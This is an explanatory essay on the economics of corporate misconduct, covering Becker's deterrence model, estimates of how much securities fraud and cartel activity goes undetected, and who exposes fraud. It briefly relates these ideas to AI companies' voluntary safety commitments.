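# How often corporate misconduct pays, and what that implies for AI companies' safety promises

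## When does breaking the rules pay a company?

Corporate misconduct is behaviour by a company, or by people acting for it, that breaks a law or does harm for which a court can make the company pay. Economists have quantified several kinds, including accounting fraud, in which a company misstates its finances to investors, and price fixing, in which competitors agree on what to charge. The bribery they study is mostly paying foreign officials to win business, which the United States outlawed in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Researchers have also studied pollution and employers who pay less than the legal minimum wage or overtime rate.

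It is hard to establish whether corporate misconduct is profitable, because most of the evidence concerns companies that regulators, journalists or lawyers caught. The question also matters for AI companies, which have made public promises about safety, many of which the law doesn't require and outsiders can't check. How much such a company would gain or lose by quietly breaking its promises depends on the same few quantities that determine whether price-fixing is profitable.

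### Becker's model

The standard tool is a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), a reprint of that article, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money some other way. The model explains offending by differences in people's benefits and costs, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary.

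Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, write the rule out for a company. Misconduct pays on average if

**gain > p × (legal penalty + reputational loss)**

Here p is the chance that the company ends up paying. The legal penalty includes fines, settlements, damages and legal costs. The reputational loss is how much the company's value falls because customers, investors, lenders or staff deal with it on worse terms afterwards.

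A company's gain from breaking a rule is the extra profit it makes compared with following the rule. Shapira and Zingales study the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 decided to keep releasing PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, around its plant in West Virginia. DuPont's gain from polluting was the roughly $19 million it saved by not building and running an incinerator. Its far larger profit on Teflon doesn't count, because DuPont could have burned the PFOA and still made that profit.

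The formula does not include harm to third parties, meaning people who have no dealings with the company. A polluter that makes its neighbours ill loses money only to the extent that the illnesses lead to lawsuits, fines or lost business.

Dividing both sides by the total penalty gives the break-even probability, the chance of being caught at which misconduct stops being profitable on average:

**break-even probability = gain ÷ (legal penalty + reputational loss)**

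Stansbury (2024), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK*, applies the same rule to employers, counting only legal penalties. An employer who must pay two dollars for every dollar withheld, if caught, breaks even at a 50% chance of detection. An employer who must repay only the missing wages breaks even at 100%, so underpayment is profitable on average unless detection is certain.

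A penalty that only takes back the gain deters little, so some laws multiply it. American law lets victims of price-fixing sue for three times their losses, and Becker justifies such multiples by the offender's chance of escaping conviction. If a cartel's gain equals its victims' losses and every victim collects in full when it is caught, triple damages make price-fixing break even at a one-in-three chance of being caught. Estimates of this break-even probability in real cases range from 19% for DuPont's decision to as much as 83% for typical American employers facing a government wage inspection.

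### A worked example, and what scandals hide

Suppose a scheme earns a company $20 million. The authorities catch one in four such schemes, and a company that is caught loses $50 million in penalties, lost business and any repayment of the original gain. The scheme would break even if the chance of being caught were 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The actual chance is 25%, so the scheme pays. The average loss is $12.5 million, which leaves an average profit of $7.5 million.

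Suppose four companies all run the scheme. Three keep their $20 million. The fourth gains $20 million but pays $50 million, so it ends $30 million down. Together they are $30 million ahead, which is again an average of $7.5 million each.

The $7.5 million is the scheme's expected value, or what it is worth on average when the company decides whether to go ahead. The realised value is what the scheme yields after any penalties the company actually pays, which here is either a $20 million gain or a $30 million loss. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, give an equation for each. The expected value of a project won with a bribe is the project's worth, minus the bribe, minus the penalty times the chance of paying it. If the authorities catch the company, the realised value is the project's worth minus the bribe and the whole penalty.

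This scheme pays on average, but someone who studies only scandals would naturally conclude that misconduct does not, because they see only the unlucky quarter of cases, each of which lost $30 million. Collecting more scandals would not correct the mistake and may even reinforce it, since a hundred losses with no gains look like overwhelming evidence. They would also need to know how many schemes nobody caught and how much those schemes earned.

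If even the caught companies profit, however, that is strong evidence that this kind of misconduct pays. If the total penalty were $15 million instead of $50 million, the caught companies would still finish $5 million ahead, so the scheme would be profitable on average whatever the chance of detection. When caught companies lose money, we need an estimate of p to tell whether the misconduct pays on average.

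The schemes that get caught may also differ from the rest, perhaps by being bigger or clumsier. In *Does Crime Pay?*, a study of price-fixing, Connor and Lande (2019) imagine a division head who has heard all the compliance warnings and is sure of being much smarter than the people who got caught. Some of those division heads are presumably right, and their schemes are missing from the data.

Scandals also give a poor idea of how common misconduct is. In the example there are four schemes for every one that comes to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) sets out to measure the fraud that goes undetected. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) points out that official statistics count only what the authorities detected and punished. In confidential records from several large multinationals, Soltes found that internal investigators had confirmed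 an average of more than two cases per company per week. This figure is strong evidence of how much misconduct stays out of sight but little evidence of what it earned, since a confirmed case need not be a scheme that enriched the company.

### Odds per scheme, odds per year, and late penalties

People quote the chance of being caught in two ways, and confusing them can lead to wrong calculations. The detection likelihood is the share of all misconduct of a given kind that is ever caught. The annual detection rate is the chance that ongoing misconduct is caught in a given year. At an annual rate of 7%, a four-year scheme has a detection likelihood of about 25%, because it could be caught in any of the four years (1 − 0.93⁴). For a ten-year scheme, the likelihood rises to about 52%.

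Even specialists can be unclear about the period that a chance of getting caught covers. Karpoff and colleagues estimate in their paper that a bribe-paying company has a 6.4% chance of facing enforcement, without giving a period. In a shorter summary of the same work, they call it the chance of getting caught "in any given year". For bribery that goes on for five years, a yearly 6.4% adds up to about 28%, more than four times the other reading. Their conclusion that bribery pays on average holds under both readings, because both figures are below the 52.8% at which they calculate it would stop paying. If that threshold were between 6.4% and 28%, the conclusion would depend on which reading was correct.

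The p in Becker's formula is usually a little lower than the chance of detection, because some companies that come under suspicion never pay. Connor and Lande allow for this by multiplying the chance of detection by the chance of conviction.

A penalty also deters less the later it is paid. A company that can earn 10% a year needs to set aside only about $19 million today to pay $50 million in ten years, so a penalty that late would leave the $20 million scheme profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. Economists call this adjustment discounting. Shapira and Zingales use it to calculate that the roughly $1.1 billion DuPont paid over PFOA between 1997 and 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984, when the company chose to keep polluting.

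### What the model assumes

The simple formula describes a company that is indifferent to risk. Becker's own version is more general. He writes the value of an offence as

**p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)**

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money and U is the satisfaction the offender gets from a given income. If each extra dollar brings the same satisfaction, the expression reduces to Y − pf, which is the company formula again. Such an offender is risk-neutral, and sees no difference between a 25% chance of losing $50 million and a 2.5% chance of losing $500 million.

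Shapira and Zingales defend the assumption because shareholders who own pieces of many companies care about averages. That seems fair for the shareholders, but the people who make the decision may feel differently. Connor and Lande concede that price-fixers could be extreme risk-seekers, in which case stopping them would take heavier penalties. Penalties are also limited by what the offender owns. A company worth $100 million cannot pay a $500 million penalty, and Becker accepts that fines alone are not enough once the harm exceeds the offender's resources.

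The model also requires the odds of being caught, which would-be offenders must estimate for themselves. Becker says explicitly that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge, and Connor and Lande doubt that many price-fixers have more than a vague notion of their chances or of the likely penalty. Predicting behaviour requires knowing the odds as the decision-makers saw them, and there is rarely a record of that. Shapira and Zingales had thousands of internal DuPont documents and still could not establish what probability the executives had in mind. They argue instead that it was very unlikely to have been above the break-even figure.

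Outsiders also struggle to estimate the other terms. Connor and Lande list costs of price-fixing that seldom become public, including the company's own legal bills, the time its managers lose and small private settlements. They believe these costs are minor next to fines and large settlements, but admit they cannot prove it.

Finally, the formula treats the company as one person with a single set of interests, but managers whose interests differ from the company's may break a law even when [doing so hurts the company](#).

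Forecasting whether particular managers will cheat depends on all of these assumptions. But calculating whether a kind of misconduct has paid on average requires only the gains, the penalties and the share of schemes that led to a penalty. The misconduct can have been profitable even if nobody involved knew the odds of a penalty. Connor and Lande keep the standard model because they know of no better one and of no evidence that it errs in a particular direction.

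### Allegations, and promises that no law backs

Most cases end in a settlement, so the data can't always establish that misconduct occurred. Dyck and colleagues describe every fraud in their study as alleged. To call a false statement fraud, a court has to find that someone intended it, and none of their cases reached a verdict. Executives have a strong reason to settle first, since their liability insurance stops covering them if a court convicts them. Some companies that settled may have done nothing wrong, so "fraud" in such studies is best read as shorthand for alleged fraud.

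It can also be unclear whether a polluter broke the rules. The 1976 American law on toxic substances treated chemicals already in use, including PFOA, as safe unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk. Most of the money DuPont eventually paid went to settling claims by people living near the plant, and only a small part went to fines.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Breaking one may not be illegal, and the legal penalty in Becker's formula can then be zero. In the earlier example, a scheme that gained $20 million cost the company $50 million if exposed. If $35 million of that cost was legal and $15 million reputational, a company that faced only the reputational cost would come out $5 million ahead even when exposed.

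An exception arises when a company misleads its investors. American securities law forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of facts that investors need to avoid being misled. A company could break this rule by telling investors it runs a safety test that it has abandoned, if the test matters enough to them. If it announces that it is dropping the test, investors have no claim under the rule because the company hasn't lied.

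## How much accounting and securities fraud is never caught?

In an average year around the turn of the century, about 3.4% of large American companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. The share committing any securities fraud is harder to estimate, because some frauds are never found. Dyck and colleagues studied what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, and estimated that about a third of frauds are detected. Dividing 3.4% by a third would mean that roughly 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

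### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, including the energy company Enron. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to check the old books carefully, because they didn't want to approve fraudulent accounts as Andersen had. Journalists and short sellers, who are investors that profit when a share price falls, also looked for fraud at these companies.

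Dyck and colleagues compare how much fraud surfaced at these companies with how much surfaced elsewhere. For any group of companies,

**caught rate = share committing fraud × detection likelihood**

Suppose the ex-Andersen companies had cheated exactly as often as the others. The share committing fraud is then the same in both groups, and it cancels when we divide one caught rate by the other. Suppose also that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the ex-Andersen companies, so that their detection likelihood was 1. That leaves

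**detection likelihood in normal times = caught rate at other companies ÷ caught rate at ex-Andersen companies**

The sample has 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all American and with more than $750 million in assets. A fraud counts if it began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because nobody expected Andersen to collapse, executives could not have started these frauds in response to the scrutiny that followed.

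Dyck and colleagues measure fraud in four ways. The narrowest covers frauds that an auditor exposed. The broadest covers restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, but excludes corrections of simple clerical errors. The other two cover class actions, in which shareholders sue together for securities fraud, and enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

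| Measure | Cases | Detection likelihood | Companies later caught, average year | Prevalence using the measure's own likelihood | Prevalence using 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds an auditor exposed | 21 | 0.29 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Restatements | 168 | 0.34 | 13.5% | 40% | 41% |
| Class actions | 63 | 0.47 | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 8% |

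The published ratios imply that 51 of the 353 ex-Andersen companies (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9%) had restatements, which gives an estimate of 0.34 (4.9 ÷ 14.4). They also imply that auditors exposed frauds at only seven ex-Andersen companies and 14 others. With two fewer ex-Andersen cases, the estimate based on those frauds would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29.

Pooling all four measures gives a detection likelihood of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49). Dyck and colleagues prefer to pool only the restatements and the frauds an auditor exposed, because a suspicious new auditor is best placed to find these. This gives their best estimate of 0.33 (0.24 to 0.45). Restatements make up 168 of the 189 cases behind it, so the famous "one-third of frauds" figure mostly describes corrected accounts.

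The estimated prevalence of securities fraud is 3.4% ÷ 0.33, or about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. For restatements, it is 13.5% ÷ 0.33, or about 41%, with an interval of 30% to 55%. Both figures are averages over 1998 to 2005, and both varied a lot within that period. The same method gives estimates of securities fraud at about 15% of large companies in 2000–2001, at the end of the dot-com boom, and 7% by 2004.

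The 10% figure uses the pooled ratio of 0.33 for class actions, although the ratio for class actions alone was 0.47. Dyck and colleagues argue that 0.47 is too high because some class actions concern wrongdoing that no auditor would find in the books. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's, for example, sued because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. New auditors would have missed similar cases at ex-Andersen companies. That's plausible, but how much too high is a matter of judgement. Using 0.47 would give a figure of about 7%.

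The 41% is easy to misread because a restatement doesn't establish that anyone meant to deceive. Claims Journal (2007) reported on a study that could link only about one in ten of the restatements it examined to fraud or illegal practices. Dyck and colleagues decline to conclude that 41% of large companies seriously misreport each year, because their filter removes clerical errors but leaves in much else that may be inconsequential. Studies like this one also rely on class-action, restatement and SEC databases, and *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* describes features of each that can badly bias results.

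### Did Andersen's clients cheat more?

If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, the experiment would overstate how much fraud stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues checked this by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000, before anyone had reason to suspect Andersen. In that period, 7.0% of Andersen's clients had committed a fraud that led to a class action, against 8.5% of other companies. Restatements were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%, though chance could explain a gap of that size.

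Similar caught rates are weak evidence by themselves. If Andersen had been a lax auditor, its clients could have cheated more and still been caught no more often. Dyck and colleagues also used two scores that other researchers had designed to flag suspicious accounts, which can be calculated from published figures whether or not a fraud has surfaced. On one score, 32% of Andersen's clients crossed the warning threshold, compared with 41% of other companies. After adjusting for industry, size and profitability, Dyck and colleagues found no reliable difference between Andersen's clients and other companies on either score.

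They also repeated the main comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra attention should have faded. If ex-Andersen companies were simply more prone to fraud, they should still have been caught more often than other companies. The ratio was 0.98 for SEC releases and 1.12 for restatements, so the difference had disappeared. For class actions it was 0.63, closer to the 0.47 of the scandal years than to 1, though with only 53 cases that could easily be chance. But if ex-Andersen companies did attract more lawsuits in ordinary times, the corrected detection likelihood for class actions would be 0.47 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.75, and fewer than 5% of large companies would have been committing securities fraud.

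After 2003, other companies did not have clearly more cases than the ex-Andersen group. This suggests that the scrutiny did not merely speed up discoveries that would have happened anyway, because in that case other companies should have caught up in those later years.

The restatement estimate is the most stable of the four. Dyck and colleagues recalculated it leaving out one industry, region or large state each time, and it stayed between 0.30 and 0.40. The estimate for frauds an auditor exposed is less stable, rising from 0.29 to 0.59 when communication and transport companies are left out. Among 7,553 smaller companies, the restatement estimate was 0.42, while the class-action estimate fell to 0.29, probably because lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much.

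### Why 10% may be a lower bound

The scrutiny surely missed some frauds, which would mean there was more hidden fraud than the experiment suggests. If it exposed only 80% of the frauds at ex-Andersen companies, the true detection likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27, and the prevalence of securities fraud would be nearly 13%. Scrutiny may have been weaker at some of these companies because, by one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. The Enron scandal probably also made people more watchful at companies that Andersen had never audited, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups and led the experiment to understate hidden fraud. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues call their 10% estimate a lower bound.

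Their estimates could overstate how common hidden misconduct was, though they describe every bias as leading to an underestimate. The calculation assumes that everything the scrutiny turned up was real. But a new auditor with no stake in the old figures might insist on correcting judgement calls that another auditor would have let stand. Lawyers may also have found it easier to win a settlement from a company with Andersen's name on its accounts.

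So the lower bound holds only if the extra allegations were sound and the frauds behind class actions go undetected as often as bad accounting does. A fair estimate for large American companies in that period is between 7% and 14%. The data mostly predate the full effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened auditing after Enron. Dyck and colleagues do not claim to know whether the law reduced fraud.

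### Statistical models of hidden fraud

Nothing like Andersen's collapse has happened since, so most other researchers have had to rely on statistical models. Wang (2005), in *Securities Fraud*, shows that looking for what caught companies have in common can mislead, because the same characteristic can affect cheating and detection in opposite ways. A complicated business, for instance, might make it easier for managers to cheat and harder for outsiders to notice. The two effects can cancel out in data on caught frauds, making the characteristic look harmless.

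Wang's later work, published in 2013, uses one equation for the chance that a company commits fraud and another for the chance that a fraud comes to light, and estimates both at once. Researchers observe only the product of the two chances, so to separate them they need something that affects one and not the other. A sudden fall in the share price after a fraud has begun is a good candidate, because it attracts lawsuits but comes too late to influence the decision to cheat. The method's weakness is that its results depend on choosing such factors correctly, and on assumptions about the shape of the equations that nobody can check against uncaught frauds.

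Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, applied this method to companies going public. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme. Dyck and colleagues infer from these results that 10% to 15% of these companies committed fraud. Hahn and colleagues (2016) used a related model to estimate a rate of 15% for the kind of accounting misconduct that the SEC investigates. Both estimates are close to the Andersen figure, though newly listed companies may differ from large established ones.

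Other researchers fit models to the accounts of known offenders, then use them to find similar accounts at other companies. Beneish and colleagues (2013) estimated in this way that 18% of companies manipulated their accounts each year between 1997 and 2005. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) used records of regulators' enforcement actions to estimate that, in an average year, 22.3% of listed American companies are misrepresenting their finances in a way that regulators could punish. An average violation lasts 3.1 years, so about 7.2% of companies start one each year. Regulators eventually sanction only 3.5% of the companies that start one.

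That 3.5% is far lower than Dyck and colleagues' one-third, partly because it includes only cases that a regulator punished. Between 2001 and 2014 the SEC issued about 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while shareholders filed about 220 class actions. The models also make mistakes. Alawadhi and colleagues' basic model, given one sanctioned company and one other, ranks the sanctioned one as more suspicious 78% of the time. That is good, but the model could still flag many honest companies whose accounts merely look odd.

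Economists also estimate the detection rate by modeling how managers decide whether to cheat, then finding the rate that makes the simulated managers behave like real ones. Using such a model, Zakolyukina (2018) estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulate their company's accounts and that the likelihood of detection is 6%. The 73% is a share of executives and includes any deliberate breach of accounting rules, so it should be much higher than the share of companies committing serious fraud in a given year.

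*Consequences of Misreporting* (Celentano, Choi and Coyle, 2026) models companies that inflate their profits to raise money more cheaply, and fits the model to about 3,000 American companies from 2003 to 2019. For the model to match how often real companies get caught, how long they misreport and by how much, a misreporting company's chance of being caught must be only 2.1% a year. In the data, 0.8% of companies are caught in a given year, which implies that about 38% are misreporting (0.8% divided by 2.1%).

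This is close to the 41% that Dyck and colleagues found for restatements, but partly by coincidence. The caught companies had misreported for 4.6 years on average, and at 2.1% a year, a scheme of that length has only about a 9% chance of being detected. Celentano and colleagues therefore think detection is less than a third as likely as the Andersen experiment suggests. They arrive at a similar prevalence because they tried to exclude honest mistakes and so started from fewer caught companies. Their 2.1% also depends on the model's assumption that managers correctly weigh the costs and benefits of cheating.

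### Asking executives

A more direct method is to ask the people who prepare the accounts. Dichev and colleagues surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies and 206 of private ones, and interviewed 12 more, according to Audit Analytics' *The Misrepresentation of Earnings; by Dichev et al*. The finance chiefs at public companies estimated that about 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent their performance. They were describing other companies, and the question included the use of leeway within accounting rules, so much of this would not be fraud. According to IR Magazine, the warning sign finance chiefs mentioned most was profit that doesn't match cash flow.

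People may not admit to a crime in a survey. Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, tested how much this matters. They asked nearly a thousand executives from companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and medium-sized American companies, about their company's conduct between 2018 and 2023. Of the executives who answered directly, 18.0% reported changing business operations to hit a short-term earnings target at the expense of long-term value, and 0.0% reported accounting fraud.

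Others took part in a list experiment, a technique for asking about sensitive behaviour without learning any individual's answer. One random group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share for whom the sensitive statement is true. In this version, an estimated 12.4% of companies had committed accounting fraud.

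The 12.4% covers about six years, so it can't be compared directly with the 10% for an average year. If a fraud lasts about three years and no company commits two, 12.4% is equivalent to roughly 4% to 6% in any one year. That is lower than Dyck and colleagues' estimate, but accounting fraud is narrower than securities fraud. List experiments are also imprecise, because they estimate a small difference between two noisy averages. The contrast between 0.0% and 12.4% is more informative than the exact figure, and suggests that direct surveys are close to useless for measuring outright fraud.

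### Traces of backdated stock options

Researchers can sometimes find hidden misconduct from public records alone. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants it, usually that day's market price. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. Some companies picked an earlier day when the price had been low and recorded the grant as if they had made it then.

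If companies chose the dates of stock option grants honestly, only about one grant in twenty would fall on the day of the month with the lowest share price. An excess of these lucky grants is a sign of backdating. The economist Erik Lie drew attention to the practice in 2005 and followed up with Randall Heron in 2007. Bebchuk and colleagues (2010), cited by Dyck and colleagues, estimate that 12% of listed companies gave their chief executives or directors suspiciously lucky grants between 1996 and 2005.

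Backdating is also an example of fraud that the scrutiny of Andersen's clients could not have caught. The experiment counted frauds that surfaced by the end of 2003, when outsiders did not yet know that companies backdated options.

### How far the estimates agree

| Source | What the estimate covers | Prevalence | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Securities fraud | 10% in an average year | 33% |
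| Dyck and colleagues | Misreporting, deliberate or not | 41% in an average year | 33% |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | Misrepresentation regulators could punish | 22% in an average year | 3.5%, counting only sanctions |
| Celentano and colleagues | Deliberate misreporting | 38% in an average year | 2.1% a year |
| Zakolyukina | Manipulation by chief executives | 73% of executives | 6% |
| Dichev and colleagues | Misleading earnings, often within the rules | 18% | Not estimated |
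| Cade and colleagues | Accounting fraud | 12% over about six years | Not estimated |

Estimates of prevalence vary largely because researchers counted different things. Most estimates of conduct serious enough to count as fraud are between 5% and 15% of companies in a given year, while most that include any deliberate distortion of the accounts are between about 20% and 40%.

The estimates differ more on the chance of being caught. All of them imply that a lot of fraud goes undetected, and the highest figure in the Andersen experiment was 0.52. But the other estimates in the table are several times lower than the Andersen figure of one-third, and different definitions of "caught" explain only part of the gap. The Andersen figure deserves more weight because it is based on a real change in scrutiny, while the lower ones depend on a model being right about companies that nobody has investigated.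 If the Andersen figure is wrong, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned these findings. Cade and colleagues show that executives will report fraud if given enough privacy, and the study's estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the older ones. Celentano and colleagues' results suggest that detection is rarer than Dyck and colleagues found, but include no direct evidence of uncaught cases.

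### Who exposes fraud

Auditors and the SEC are supposed to catch fraud, but they expose only a small part of the fraud that becomes known. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. They credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron. Sherron Watkins, the employee often described as the whistleblower, contributed after the story had started to come out.

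In about 30% of cases the company revealed the fraud itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the 152 cases exposed by someone else, employees exposed 17%, short sellers 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10%, the SEC 7%, and shareholders and their lawyers about 3% each. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raises the media's share to 24%, presumably because exposing a big scandal helps a journalist's career more than exposing a small one.

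These shares cover only frauds that surfaced, so they can't show who is best placed to find the rest.

People who come across evidence of fraud in their normal work have an advantage over outsiders who have to search for it. But employees often suffer badly for speaking up. More than a third of those who did so stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Many said afterwards, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

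Auditors also have weak incentives to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within the year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Dyck and colleagues found no clear evidence that whistleblowing auditors made up for this by winning new business. Journalists who exposed fraud, however, were more likely to be promoted than colleagues in similar jobs.

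Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards matter most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare also had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries, so the rewards do not appear to have encouraged false accusations.

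Auditors exposed 6% of the detected frauds before the Enron scandal and 24% after it, while the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. New accounting standards had by then given auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also gave whistleblowers new legal protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this led more employees to come forward.

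## How often are cartels, polluters and other violators caught?

Andersen's collapse let researchers see accounting fraud that would normally have stayed hidden. For other kinds of misconduct, they have mostly had to reason from the cases authorities caught or compare the official record with an independent measurement. The most cited result is that about 15% of price-fixing cartels are detected each year, but that figure is an upper bound, and the true rate could be a small fraction of it.

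### Estimates from how long cartels last

*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimates that a cartel's chance of indictment was at most 13% to 17% a year. The estimate is based on the lifespans of 184 cartels that the US Department of Justice had convicted between 1961 and 1988. If the authorities caught cartels quickly, few would reach their tenth year, so a large number of old cartels among the convicted suggests slow detection. If a cartel's chance of ending is the same every year, that chance is roughly one divided by the average lifespan.

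Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) later applied the method to the European Union in *Cartels*, and García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019) applied it to cases that the Spanish competition authority had decided, in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*. The newest estimate using the method is for Peru, by Galano and García Oré (2026) in *Probability of Cartel Detection*.

| Source | Convicted or sanctioned cartels | Average duration | Estimated yearly rate |
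|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 in the US, 1961–1988 | 5.2 to 7.3 years | 13% to 17% |
| Combe and colleagues | 86 in the EU, 1969–2007 | 7.5 to 7.8 years | 13% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | 70 in Spain, 2011–2018 | 9.4 years | 10.7% |
| Galano and García Oré | 44 in Peru, 1992–2024 | 3.5 years | 25% (18% to 31%) |

The rates in the last column reflect almost nothing except how long the cartels lasted. Peru has the highest rate because the cartels its authority sanctioned were short-lived, and Galano and García Oré warn against treating this as a sign of stronger enforcement. If an authority got better at uncovering old, well-hidden cartels, its estimated detection rate would fall.

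### Cartels that collapse on their own

A more basic problem is that cartels can end without being caught, for instance because the market changes or a member starts undercutting the others. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, showed that the lifespans of convicted cartels can be used to estimate only the chance that a cartel ends in a given year for any reason. They estimated this chance at 17% for American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985.

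To see why, suppose the authorities convict 100 cartels that had lasted five years and 83 that had lasted six. The number drops by 17% because 17% of all cartels still running at five years ended before reaching six. The drop would be the same whether those cartels had collapsed or the authorities had caught them.

If c is the yearly chance of collapse, and d is the yearly chance of discovery for a cartel that hasn't collapsed, then

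**chance of ending = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − d)**

Many combinations of c and d give 17%:

| Collapse each year | Discovery each year | Share of cartels ever caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 41% |
| 15% | 2.4% | 12% |

In the middle row, 10 of every 100 cartels collapse in a year and the authorities catch 7 of the other 90, or 7.8%. They therefore catch 7 of the 17 cartels that end that year, or 41%. All three rows fit the data on cartel lifespans equally well. Harrington and Wei conclude that the share of cartels that escape could be anything from almost none to almost all.

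The last column assumes that nobody discovers a cartel after it has collapsed. That assumption is too pessimistic where a leniency programme spares companies that confess, because a member of a collapsed cartel has no future cartel profits to lose by confessing. If every collapse led to a confession, the authorities would eventually catch every cartel, whatever the collapse rate.

Many people have drawn conclusions from the 15% figure that it doesn't support. A 2014 brief to an American appeals court cited the early American and European estimates as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei say there is no basis for inferring any such figure. They add that one of them once made a related mistake by treating 15% as the yearly chance of being caught and convicted.

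Economists also disagreed about whether convicted cartels are typical. Bryant and Eckard suspected that uncaught cartels last longer. Others argued that many cartels form and fall apart too quickly to be noticed, so convicted cartels are unusually long-lived. Harrington and Wei show that both effects are real and tend to cancel out. Short-lived cartels are over-represented among the convicted if they are easy to discover, and under-represented if they are unstable. In Harrington and Wei's sample of 224 cartels, the average lifespan was 5.8 years, and they estimate that the average for all cartels was between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. The 17% is therefore a fairly reliable estimate of the rate at which cartels end, but the data don't show how much of it is due to collapse and how much to discovery.

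The uncertainty matters in Peru, where the competition authority sets fines by dividing a cartel's illegal profit by an assumed chance of detection. That chance has averaged about 54%, and Galano and García Oré suggest that the fines are too low, based on their own estimate of 25%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because their estimate is a yearly rate, which adds up to about 63% over 3.5 years. But 25% is also an upper limit on the yearly rate, so they may well be right that the authority overestimates the chance of detection.

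### Companies caught more than once

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, putting them back and checking how many fish in a later catch have marks, a method called capture-recapture. If they mark 100 fish, and 10 of the 50 they catch later have marks, then about a fifth of all the fish are marked and the lake holds about 500. In *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, Ormosi (2014) applied a version of this method to companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels. These companies keep trading after they are caught, and the Commission catches some of them again.

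The working-paper version, Ormosi (2011), covers 110 cases from the mid-1980s to 2005. They involved 492 companies, of which the Commission caught 94 more than once. The method infers missed opportunities from the gaps between captures. Suppose the Commission caught a company in years 1 and 3 but not in years 2 or 4. Since the company was still there to catch in year 3, the method assumes that it was there in year 2 as well and escaped. Let p be the chance that the Commission catches such a company in a given year, and s the chance that the company remains catchable from one year to the next. After the first capture, the probability of this record is

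**s(1 − p) × sp × [(1 − s) + s(1 − p)]**

The first part describes year 2, when the company was catchable but escaped, and the second describes the capture in year 3. The bracket covers both possibilities for year 4, since the company either was no longer catchable or escaped again. Ormosi looked for the values of p and s that best explain all the companies' actual records, letting p vary from year to year.

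His estimate of p, the annual detection rate, was under 20% in all but three years, and often under 10%. The published version extends the data to 2009 and finds a usual range of 10% to 20%, according to García-Verdugo and colleagues. The result in its abstract, "less than a fifth of cartelising firms are discovered", is therefore a yearly figure, not the share of companies that are ever caught. A rate of 15% a year would add up to a detection likelihood of about 62% over six years.

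Ormosi also found that only 29% of companies remained catchable into the year after being caught, compared with 88% in other years. The rest may have stopped fixing prices, gone out of business or learned to hide better, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

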